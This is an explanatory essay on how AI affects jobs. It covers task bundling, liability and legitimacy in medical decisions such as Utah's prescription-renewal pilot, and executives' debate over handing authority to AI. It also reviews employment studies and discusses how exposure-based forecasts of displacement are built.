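Several American states have recently changed who may make a medical decision, though not all in the same way. A California law that took effect in January 2025 bars health insurers from using AI alone to refuse care as medically unnecessary. A physician or another qualified professional must make that decision. Insurers can still automate approvals, so the law requires a person only for refusals. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, though therapists may still use it for administrative work.

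State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, but Utah has a "regulatory sandbox" that lets officials waive state laws for promising technology. In January 2026, the state launched a pilot in which a chatbot called Doctronic renews prescriptions. Utah is the first US state to let AI do this without a doctor, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or, if something needs more attention, transfers the patient to one of the company's doctors.

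ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that doctors reviewed every renewal in the pilot's initial phase, and that in July the company expected to drop this review soon. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of the company, hopes that AI will eventually take over many routine tasks, including ordering and analysing tests, so that doctors can manage thousands more patients. Doctors would keep their authority under that plan, but the same number of patients would need far fewer doctors.

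Utah's pilot also shows that an AI service can have legal permission but lack legitimacy. None of the five AI specialists who oversee the pilot is a doctor. The head of the state's medical licensing board said its members learned of the launch from the news, and in March eleven of them asked the state to halt the pilot. The FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, while legislators in states including Iowa and Idaho have proposed formal licences for AI medical services.

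Renewing an existing prescription is much easier to separate from a doctor's other work than diagnosing a new illness, so the pilot changes little about what AI does. It does, however, greatly change who is allowed to renew prescriptions.

### When someone else takes on the liability

A firm can remove a person from a decision that the law leaves open if somebody else agrees to pay for the mistakes. Let $a$ be the price of an AI reading, $\ell$ the cost per reading of covering the AI's errors, and $w$ the cost of a physician's reading, including the physician's own insurance. With equal value to the patient otherwise, AI alone is cheaper if

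$$a + \ell < w$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a physician's reading costs $30, an AI reading costs $2 and the average successful claim costs $400,000. If the AI's errors lead to one successful claim in every 20,000 readings, claims add $20 per reading, and AI alone is cheaper at $22. At one claim in every 10,000, AI alone costs $42 and the physician keeps the work. Like the separation cost in Garicano and colleagues' model, liability here is an added cost that better AI can reduce.

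American insurers have often declined to quote a price for covering AI. Mousa reports that standard malpractice contracts now often cover only interpretations that a licensed physician has reviewed, and that the insurer Berkley offers an "Absolute AI Exclusion". A faulty algorithm could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed, whereas a careless radiologist harms only their own patients. Insurers can spread the risk of many unrelated mistakes much more easily than that of a single mistake repeated everywhere.

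Developers can take on the liability themselves. Digital Diagnostics sells IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes without a physician reading them. The company promises to reimburse clinics for damages caused by the software's errors if the clinics follow the FDA's conditions. The patient must be an adult who has not already been diagnosed with this eye damage, and the photographs must meet a set standard. If the photographs do not meet it, the software has to stop and refer the patient to a specialist. These limits make the risk small enough for a company to accept and leave the difficult cases to people.

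The law can also shift liability towards developers. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so people injured by defective AI will be able to claim against its maker without proving negligence. This gives developers a reason to be careful about selling autonomous systems, but it also weakens the argument that only a human professional can be made to pay compensation.

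### Institutions that took centuries to build

Garicano accepts that AI could in principle acquire the standing to hold residual decision rights. But he argues that the institutions behind human authority, such as company registries, professional licensing and courts that can compel testimony, took centuries to develop, and that AI has no equivalents. Until it does, he writes, "some human will have to hold the residual decision rights."

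AI's lack of legal personhood is a good reason to doubt that an AI will soon sit on a board or appear in court as a defendant. It is a weaker reason to expect a person in each job, because a company already has legal standing and can sign contracts, buy insurance and pay damages for what its software does. Neither IDx-DR nor Utah had to wait for courts to recognise AI as a legal person. IDx-DR needed a cautious regulator and a willing manufacturer, and Utah needed only an existing power to waive its laws.

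Companies cannot acquire legitimacy so easily. An employee who loses a dispute over next year's budget may accept the decision from a manager who heard both sides but resent the same decision from a program. Garicano does not measure this, and attitudes could change as people get used to programs making such decisions. If he is right, the need for legitimacy protects jobs most when the work consists of settling conflicts, and much less when people mainly want a correct answer. Legitimacy also requires only "some human", so one person might settle disputes for a much larger organisation than before.

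### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly over the broader question of whether people should hand authority to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Amodei. In February, he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and in 2024 he suggested that AI systems might lead research projects and give people orders. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions than AI.

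Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea." Neither named Anthropic. The company told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei responded the day the report appeared. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination, and accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted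 that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

Amodei mainly distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He supports AI completing whole tasks in many cases, though he said that severe job disruption could be a reason to slow it down. Reading a mammogram would be a task of this kind. Altman and Wang were also defending people's control over society. A few officials and executives could keep that control even if far fewer radiologists signed reports.

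## What employment data show so far

Hiring records should show an effect of AI sooner than total employment does. A hospital that needs fewer people to read scans, for example, can stop advertising for them long before it dismisses anyone. But hiring also falls in ordinary slumps, so the table includes a slump alongside the five views of what AI does to jobs.

| View | Hiring | Pay | Job content | Seniority |
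|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly separation protects jobs | Falls mainly in weak bundles, if customers buy little more | Falls in weak bundles | Shrinks in weak bundles | Juniors lose if their tasks are easier to separate |
| Complementary tasks protect jobs | Depends on demand until machines do most tasks | Can rise, then falls | More time on the remaining tasks | No clear prediction |
| Agents absorb neighbouring steps | Depends on demand | No clear prediction | More checking of finished work | No clear prediction |
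| AI replaces whole jobs | Falls, perhaps suddenly | Falls | Unchanged until the job goes | Juniors lose first |
| Firms redraw jobs | Rises for some jobs, falls for others | Follows the skills the new job needs | New combinations of tasks | Juniors lose where seniors absorb their work |
| Ordinary slump, no AI effect | Falls, then recovers | Grows slowly | Unchanged | Juniors lose first |

A fall in junior hiring is consistent with the views in four of the six rows, including the one that doesn't involve AI. Data on pay and job content would better distinguish between these views, but most studies count only employees or vacancies.

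### Agents and job advertisements

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents separately from other uses of AI. Its data on AI use come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the tokens used worldwide. The paper counts a response as agentic if it ends with the model calling an outside tool, for instance to run code or query a database. Agentic responses made up 8.5% of OpenRouter's tokens in September 2025 and 76.8% a year later.

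The employment data are 34.8 million job advertisements from 1,784 listed companies in the United States, posted between January 2022 and July 2026. Borri and colleagues had no direct record of how much each company used agents, so they inferred its exposure from share prices by estimating

$$r_{i,\tau} = \alpha_i + \beta_i F_\tau + \gamma_i m_\tau + \epsilon_{i,\tau}$$

Here $r_{i,\tau}$ is the return on company $i$'s shares in week $\tau$, $m_\tau$ is the return on the whole market, and $F_\tau$ is that week's growth in agentic tokens. The company's exposure is $\beta_i$, estimated over 26 weeks. It is high if the shares tend to return more than expected, given the market's return, in weeks when agent use grows quickly.

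Borri and colleagues found that companies whose exposure to AI agents was one standard deviation higher had 2.11% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months and 3.20% lower growth over nine, after controlling for industry, size and recent performance. Exposure to AI use in general did not predict growth in job advertisements once they also controlled for exposure to agents.

Investors might favour a company because they already expect it to cut staff for some other reason, which would produce the same pattern. To deal with this, Borri and colleagues used each company's exposure from just before 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent that could handle longer tasks with less supervision. Companies with exposure one standard deviation higher had 4.73% lower growth in job advertisements over the following six months. Exposure made no detectable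 difference in any month they checked before the release, back to January 2024. After controlling for general AI exposure, the estimate is slightly smaller, at about 82 fewer advertisements out of 2,006 for an average company.

These are relative figures. In the six months after the release, advertisements fell by about 6% at the most exposed quarter of companies and rose by about 1% at the least exposed quarter. Over nine months, they fell by about 1% at the most exposed quarter and rose by about 7% at the least exposed. Much of the nine-month gap therefore comes from growth at companies with little exposure.

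Junior and mid-level jobs account for the decline. With general AI exposure held fixed, one standard deviation more exposure to agents went with 4.54% lower growth in advertisements for non-senior positions. For senior positions, growth was 0.39% lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Greater exposure to agents also went with 5.23% lower growth in advertisements that did not mention using AI tools, but made almost no difference for those that did. Firms may be protecting jobs in which a person works with AI, as the bundling view would suggest. But only 2.3% of advertisements mentioned such tools, and exposed companies may have started mentioning them in advertisements for jobs they would have advertised anyway.

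The seniority pattern fits both whole-job replacement and Gans's case, in which senior staff use AI to do work that juniors used to do. The wording of job advertisements could help distinguish them. If advertisements for senior jobs at exposed companies began to list tasks that used to appear in junior ones, the work would have moved up to senior staff. If those tasks disappeared from all advertisements, AI might be doing them alone. Borri and colleagues used the text to classify jobs but did not track tasks from one job to another.

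### What share prices can and cannot reveal

This study rates a company as highly exposed if its shares rise when agents spread. A company that investors expect AI-run rivals to ruin would therefore be rated as less exposed. If such companies also stopped hiring, the study would underestimate the effect of agents. This makes the method poorly suited to detecting job losses caused by competition from differently organised firms.

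A high score also doesn't show why investors like a company. The company might save on staff by using agents, or it might sell something that agents need. Borri and colleagues checked the measure against companies' regulatory filings over the next six months. One standard deviation more exposure raised the chance that a company would mention AI agents by 1.39 percentage points, from an average of 5.5%. The measure evidently captures something about agents, though a company can mention them without using them to replace anyone.

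The results by occupation fit less well with the idea that agents are taking over tasks. Claude Code is mainly a tool for programmers, yet after its release, the estimated fall for one standard deviation of exposure was 2.80% in production and transport jobs, about the same as the 2.27% in management, business, science and the arts. The estimate for technology and telecommunications companies was small and statistically insignificant, while the largest was in health. An agent that writes software has little direct effect on how many drivers a company needs. The figures would fit better with companies deciding to hire less across all jobs, which could result from savings on agents, caution about the future or weak sales.

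The study also compares companies, so it cannot show how many jobs agents have removed from the economy. Exposed companies could lose customers and staff to less exposed ones without changing total employment. Each company's exposure is also only roughly estimated, from 26 weekly returns. Random error in those estimates usually makes an effect harder to detect, so it is a less serious problem than the possibility that another event in late 2025 affected the same companies.

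### Young workers in payroll records

Unlike job advertisements, payroll records show how many people firms employ. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. The August 2026 version follows the same firms through June 2026 and sorts occupations into five groups by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues.

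From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. More experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group rose by about 4%.

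The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed occupations. Departures from these occupations fell at least as much as departures from the least exposed ones, so mass dismissals cannot explain the gap. Reduced hiring is consistent with most of the views, since a firm can leave a vacancy unfilled and move a junior's tasks to software or to a senior colleague. Total employment has grown, which is evidence against a sudden collapse of whole occupations so far.

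Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused. One reason for caution is that occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates. Among firms the researchers can follow back to 2018, adjusting for this shrinks the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 18 percentage points to 9. The adjustment would remove part of a real effect if AI substitutes for what people learn at college, so the two figures are best read as a range.

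Their other check compares ADP with the American Community Survey, a large government survey. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points at ADP's firms but 2 points in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero. Large firms make up a larger share of ADP's sample than of the whole economy. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources agree closely, and both show gaps of more than 20 points. The decline in young people's office jobs is therefore better established than the headline figure for the whole economy.

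Pay has changed much less. In the ADP data, base pay followed similar paths in more and less exposed occupations, and Borri and colleagues found no fall in advertised pay at exposed companies. But Azar and colleagues found the reverse across American occupations, with lower wages and no detectable change in employment. ADP's pay figures leave out bonuses and shares, and salaries adjust slowly, so the base pay data are weak evidence against any of the views. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the two effects in Autor and Thompson's theory may cancel out, because AI removes expert tasks from some jobs and inexpert ones from others.

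### Testing for an ordinary slump

The main rival explanation is that firms stopped hiring for reasons unrelated to AI. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) reports an argument by Google economists that the market for young workers began to deteriorate before ChatGPT was widely available, while the Federal Reserve was sharply raising interest rates. The OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026) also says that the trend predates language models, and that available evidence does not show that AI is causing weaker outcomes for young people.

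*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares young and older workers in exposed and other jobs, and finds that young people in exposed jobs also lost ground in earlier contractions. A fall in employment among young workers in exposed occupations is therefore not enough to show that AI is the cause. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, which reviews the 2025 version of the payroll study, adds that exposed occupations may differ from others in how much firms over-hired during the pandemic and how easily the work can be done remotely.

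The size and duration of the decline are harder to explain this way. In the payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level during the pandemic. By November 2022 it was back to roughly its 2018–2019 level, and it then fell about 17 points below that. The end of a hiring boom can explain the return to the earlier level but not the further fall, which continued after interest rates had stabilised and begun to come down. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the estimated gap, from 17.9 points to 17.8.

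Tucker (*You're (not) Hired*, 2026) finds more mixed evidence in US government records that link employers to employees. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed combinations of industry and state over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to interest-rate policy, but finds no evidence that the policy caused the rapid drop in hiring. These records cover far more of the economy than ADP's, but they identify industries, not occupations.

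A slump in a firm's sales could also reduce its junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues address this by comparing jobs that are more and less exposed to AI within the same firm, since a slump would affect both. The estimates for young workers are still negative, but their precision varies with the sample, and they changed more than the main results when the team revised its data processing.

Another approach, closer to measuring actual use of AI, is to compare firms that have adopted it with firms that have not. HCAMag's *The entry-level job is disappearing* describes a study by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger that covers 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. After six quarters, junior employment at adopting firms had fallen by about 9% relative to other firms, mostly because of reduced hiring, while senior employment kept rising. However, firms choose whether to adopt AI,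 and those that do may already be planning to reorganise. AI may also affect the comparison firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) for both problems.

### Studies that find little or no effect

Norway provides one of the clearest results against large job losses. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Kostøl, 2026) uses records of all private-sector employment there, so the choice of firms cannot distort the result as it might in the ADP data. From October 2022 to February 2026, employment grew by 0.1% in the most exposed occupations and by 0.3% in the least exposed. This difference of 0.2 percentage points rules out large overall losses in Norway's exposed occupations during that period, but a rise among senior workers could still have offset a fall among juniors.

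*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) studies a group that should be vulnerable to AI. It uses the US government's monthly household survey to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who have no degree. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to either group. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change this conclusion. The data are recent enough to cover the spread of agents, which the Norwegian data largely miss.

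It can still be true alongside the payroll results. A graduate who wanted to be a software developer but took a job in a shop is not on the payroll of an exposed occupation, but is not unemployed either. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the losses among people aged 22 to 25, whose total employment fell by only 2%. Atkinson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculates that even if every job lost among young people in the most exposed occupations had left someone unemployed, the US unemployment rate would have risen by just 0.1 percentage points since November 2022.

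The California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) finds no statewide rise in claims from occupations exposed to AI through May 2026. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, it also contains suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in those occupations. Unemployment claims track job losses well, but they are a poor measure of how many people never got their first job, which is where the payroll studies find the effect.

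Executives also report small effects. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which 69% of businesses had adopted AI but saw little change in employment. Brookings warns that companies have an incentive to credit AI with hiring decisions they made for other reasons. This would tend to exaggerate AI's effect, which makes the small figures more believable. But the survey ended in January 2026, when agentic responses made up less than a third of OpenRouter's tokens.

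### Freelance work, where tasks are already separate

A client who hires a freelancer to translate a brochure has already separated that task from the rest of the business's work. If employees are protected because their tasks are hard to separate, AI should affect freelancers sooner. For a freelancer who sells only one task, unbundling also replaces the whole job, because no other tasks remain.

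Freelance markets did respond quickly to ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research on one online platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. If both figures refer to the same writers, they earned about 3% less per job. Other research cited in the report found that demand for writing and translation dropped sharply while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. The later study by OpenAI and Upwork also found a steep fall in content writing.

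The fall in earnings matches the bundling view's prediction for tasks that are easy to separate, and it contrasts with the flat base pay in ADP's records. But a client can offer a freelancer less for the next article without breaking a contract or upsetting a team, so freelance prices would move faster than employees' pay even if all tasks were equally easy to separate. These early figures also concern a chatbot that wrote text on request. They show how a market for single tasks reacts to a cheap substitute, but not how agents affect people who sell larger projects.

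### Whether the data measure the strength of a bundle

These employment studies sort occupations or firms by exposure to AI, recorded use of AI or share prices. None measures what it would cost to separate an occupation's tasks. Borri and colleagues found that three common occupational scores were poor predictors of which companies would advertise fewer jobs. Garicano and colleagues would expect a score that leaves out separation costs to perform badly. But the scores could also have performed badly because they were out of date, or because companies cut hiring across the board.

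The payroll study includes two measures that come closer to capturing how easily tasks can be separated. One uses Anthropic's records to distinguish occupations where people mostly hand work over to Claude from those where they work on it with Claude. For people aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation increase in handing work over. This association weakened with age and was close to zero for workers over 40. Working with Claude was associated with slightly faster growth among older workers. These results fit the bundling view, since a task that people readily hand over is probably easy to separate. However, the records cover what people do with a chatbot, including people outside the occupation, and can't be used to tell whether an employer could remove the task from a worker's job.

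The other measure estimates how much an occupation depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and cannot easily write down. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that mid-career and senior employment grew faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge, even after controlling for education. Tacit knowledge makes tasks hard to hand over, but it also makes workers harder to replace in single-task jobs, so this measure cannot isolate the effect of bundling.

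A direct test would need a score for separation cost, $S_o$, that researchers had measured before AI reached the occupation. With $X_o$ for exposure and $g_o$ for later employment growth, they could then estimate

$$g_o = a + bX_o + cS_o + dX_oS_o$$

If customers buy little more when prices fall, the bundling view predicts that $b$ is negative and $d$ is positive, meaning that exposure reduces growth less where tasks are harder to separate. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1, $b$ is −20 and $d$ is 15. Full exposure would then lower growth by 20 percentage points in the weakest bundle and by 5 in the strongest. Whole-job replacement would predict a $d$ close to zero where AI could already do every task in a job.

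The test would also have to allow for demand. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations the US government considers exposed to AI fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while overall employment grew by 0.8%. Some kinds of secretary had among the largest job losses, but the number of medical secretaries and assistants grew quickly. Their work may be harder to separate from patient care, or clinics may have had more patients. Comparing job titles cannot distinguish between these explanations, but comparing records of the same tasks in clinics with similar growth in patient numbers could.

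## What bundling changes in forecasts of displacement

Nobody has yet measured separation costs across occupations, so forecasters still start from exposure. This is reasonable because exposure scores cover nearly every occupation, researchers can compute them before any job has changed, and anyone who doubts a score can look up the tasks behind it.

### How researchers build an exposure score

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, started with O\*NET's list of 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering its quality. In the version of the score that Anthropic later adopted, a task counts as 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the weighted average

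$$E = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the rating of task $i$ and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Suppose an occupation has five equally weighted tasks, two rated 1, two rated 0.5 and one rated 0. Its exposure is 0.6. If the unexposed task takes half of the working day and the others share the rest equally, weighting by time lowers the score to 0.375.

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 19% of US workers could see at least half of their tasks affected. The share depends heavily on what developers add to the language model. Based on human ratings, 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone, but up to 49% did when the raters also allowed for other generative models and supporting software.

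These 2023 ratings have been a good guide to where people use AI. Anthropic found that tasks rated 1 accounted for 68% of Claude's use and tasks rated 0 for only 3%.

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a successor called *observed exposure*. A task counts only if a language model could speed it up and people already use Claude for it at work. The measure gives automated use full weight and augmentation half, and it gives more weight to tasks that take more of the worker's time. In computing and mathematical occupations, the older score is 94%, while Claude covers 33% of tasks. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising prescription refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Utah's pilot suggests that permission may be the obstacle.

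The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 percentage points less employment growth from 2024 to 2034 for every 10 percentage points of observed exposure. The older score has no such relationship with the projections. However, this shows only that two forecasts agree, and Anthropic's data cover one company's users. Observed exposure also lacks part of the older score's advantage, because it counts a task only after people have started using AI for it.

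### Why one forecast was 47% and another 9%

Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast is the best-known test of this approach. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand, marking one as automatable only if they were confident that machines could do all of its tasks. They then used a statistical model to extend the labels to other occupations, based on nine O\*NET measures of abilities that machines lacked, such as originality and persuasion. Occupations with an estimated probability of automation above 70% accounted for 47% of US jobs.

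Frey and Osborne described these jobs as potentially automatable over "perhaps a decade or two". Others turned this into a forecast of job losses. ITIF's *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), for example, describes their finding as an estimate that technology would probably eliminate 47% of jobs within 20 years.

In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated that about 9% of jobs were at high risk. They used a survey in which workers reported what they did, so two people in the same occupation could have different scores. Suppose an occupation of 1,000 clerks scores 75%. Frey and Osborne's method counts all 1,000 as high-risk. If the survey shows that 900 of them also deal with customers, and this lowers their scores to 60%, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn's method counts only the other 100.

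The total at high risk fell because most people in high-risk occupations reported at least some work that machines did badly. Differences between workers could instead have raised it, since some people in low-risk occupations do mostly routine work. Part of the fall may be statistical, because scores predicted from survey answers tend to bunch around the average, so few exceed a high cut-off.

Both figures are estimates of how many jobs machines could take over almost entirely. In the lower one, the 900 clerks count as fairly safe because they deal with customers, which is reasonable only if that task is hard to separate from the paperwork. Otherwise, a firm could give the paperwork to software and have a few clerks handle all the customers. The 9% figure therefore depends on the assumption that tasks are strongly bundled, but it is not based on any measure of how strongly.

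Neither number resembles what happened to employment. In *Behind the headline number* (2019), Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's scores with changes in US employment by occupation from 2013 to 2018, and called the predictions "anything but accurate". They particularly criticised the subjective labelling of whole occupations as automatable. Seven years after the forecast, Frey told the New Statesman that it was still "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". The longer of the forecast's two horizons runs to 2033, so its claim about what machines could do is still open.

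Automation risk scores may be better at ranking jobs than at predicting how many will be lost. An OECD study of 21 countries, *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, found that employment grew in every country over about a decade, but by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk ones. A forecast that high-risk jobs would disappear would have been badly wrong, even though they did grow more slowly.

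Rankings of which work is most exposed to automation also go out of date. Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, used language models to break 1,961 work activities into 15,817 small actions, then grouped the actions by wording. Planning and design is the most exposed group by recent measures, and physical work with tools is the least exposed. Frey and Osborne's earlier scores put these two groups in the opposite order. Gao and Huang attribute part of the reversal to what counted as automation in each period. They conclude that forecasters should rely on the structure of work, which lasts longer than any ranking.

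### Two occupations with the same exposure

In a hypothetical example, 100 loan brokers and 100 property managers handle cases that each consist of six one-hour tasks. AI can do three of the six tasks in each occupation, so both occupations are 50% exposed. A forecaster who subtracted the exposed tasks would predict that 50 jobs would remain in each.

The loan broker gathers documents, extracts the figures, drafts an application, advises the client, negotiates with lenders and settles the terms. AI can do the first three of these tasks consecutively. The property manager drafts a letter, talks to the tenant, checks the rent account, inspects the flat, writes a report and resolves the dispute. AI can do the first, third and fifth of these tasks, so its work alternates with the manager's.

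Suppose briefing the AI and checking its work takes $h$ hours for each unbroken run of AI tasks. A case with $m$ runs then needs $3 + mh$ hours of human work. If AI costs almost nothing, wages hold steady and firms pass the full saving on to customers, the number of jobs becomes

$$100\left(\frac{3+mh}{6}\right)^{1-\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. The broker has one run per case and the property manager has three.

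| Hand-off time per run | Rise in sales per 1% fall in price | Loan brokers | Property managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 0.5% | 75 | 84 |
| 24 minutes | 1.5% | 133 | 120 |
| 1 hour | 0.5% | 82 | 100 |
| 1 hour | 1.5% | 122 | 100 |

At the same level of exposure to AI, an occupation could lose a quarter of its jobs or grow by a third. When hand-offs take an hour, AI saves the property managers no time, so their firms don't change the job.

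Demirer and colleagues' fragmentation index is meant to capture this difference in task order. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) instead look at how concentrated exposure is in a few tasks. According to Anthropic's summary, they argue that higher average exposure reduces demand for workers, but that concentration can counteract this. The brokers and property managers would score the same on that measure too, since each occupation has three fully exposed tasks and three unexposed ones.

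### What a better forecast would measure

A forecaster would need to know how long each task takes, which tasks come next to each other, what each hand-off costs and how customers respond to price. The data on time are the most advanced. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) converts workers' answers about how often they do each task into a yearly count, from 0 for never to 2,080 for hourly or more. A task's share of the job is its count divided by the total for all tasks. On average, an occupation's top three tasks make up about 31% of its work. Tasks exposed to software built on language models account for 42% of employment but 52% of the wage bill.

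O\*NET does not record how long a task takes, so Bouquet and Sheffi have to treat every occurrence as equally long. A lawyer who answers email every hour and drafts a contract twice a week would have yearly counts of 2,080 and 104, which gives email 20 times the weight. If an email takes three minutes and a contract eight hours, contracts take eight times as much of the lawyer's time as email.

O\*NET does not record task order either, but computer records of real cases, like those Demirer and colleagues used, could provide some of this information for office work.

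*A Task-Interdependency Model of Complex Collaboration Towards Human-Centered Crowd Work* (Lee and Makridis, 2023) measures hand-offs with an index of coordination intensity, which averages six O\*NET activities: getting information, processing it, monitoring, communicating with colleagues, planning work and coordinating other people. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher in 2002–2004 had 4 percentage points less growth in automation by 2018. Industries with more coordination are more exposed to language models, but this relationship becomes negative after controls for demographics and skills.

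The index is a doubtful measure of bundle strength. In Lee and Makridis's model, people spend time picking up context only for work that someone else did. A firm that puts all the closely connected tasks into one job therefore reduces the coordination the job needs, even though splitting that job would be expensive. A high score may mean that a firm has already split up tasks that are expensive to separate. Language models are also good at getting and processing information.

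Their paper contains a more promising idea. Suppose one worker does half of a task in five hours, and an equally skilled colleague takes eight hours to finish it. The extra three hours went on picking up context, so the task's interdependence is 3/5, or 0.6. Researchers could run the same test with an agent in place of either worker, across many occupations, before firms reorganise the work.

Better data on AI use are also becoming available. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* describes a nationally representative US survey in which respondents see the ten most important tasks in their occupation and report which ones they do and which ones AI helps with. O\*NET Center's *AI Impact Review* proposes 16 indexes of AI's impact. O\*NET already surveys workers about individual tasks, so it could also ask how long each task takes and what they do after it.

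Forecasters currently have the most experimental evidence about work that is easiest to separate. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) classify tasks by how much knowledge and context they need, how clear the goal is and how much they depend on other tasks. More than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks, and a large productivity gain on such a task is weak evidence about a job made up of connected tasks.

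How customers respond to price depends on the product, so even perfect task data would not show it. Gans includes this response among six questions to ask before turning an exposure score into a forecast. One reader of his essay raised a more basic problem. If how work is organised determines where one task ends and another begins, the tasks on a list may change when firms reorganise. Forecasters would then have to update their measurements as well as their predictions.

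### When early data point the wrong way

Forecasters often extend recent trends, which works about as well as any other method in ordinary times. Anthropic notes that official US occupational projections have got the direction of change right but added little beyond what a straight-line extension of past data would show. Atalay (2020) reports in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* that the projections generally perform well, but that the 7% growth they predicted for telemarketers between 2010 and 2020 did not happen.

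A straight-line forecast is least useful when firms switch all at once. Suppose a property manager costs $240 a case, and an agent that can handle the whole case costs $1,000 this year, $500 next year and $250 the year after. Firms keep all their managers for those three years. In the fourth year the agent costs $125, and the managers could all lose their jobs. The first three years of employment data would have shown no effect, even though the agent's price halved each year. In a real occupation, firms have different costs and contracts, which would spread the losses over several years, but the early data could still look flat.

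Scattered tasks protected the property managers while AI could do only half of their work. They offer no protection from an agent that does the whole case. More generally, suppose bundling means that AI has to become $k$ times cheaper before a firm replaces anyone. If the price of AI falls at a continuous rate $g$ a year, bundling delays replacement by

$$\frac{\ln k}{g}$$

years. An eightfold hurdle lasts three years if the price halves every year, but almost 20 years if it falls by 10% a year. Two forecasters could agree completely about how strong a bundle is and still disagree about whether it will protect someone until retirement. The delay becomes permanent only if no price would be low enough, for example because the law continues to require a person.

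### What current forecasts assume about bundles

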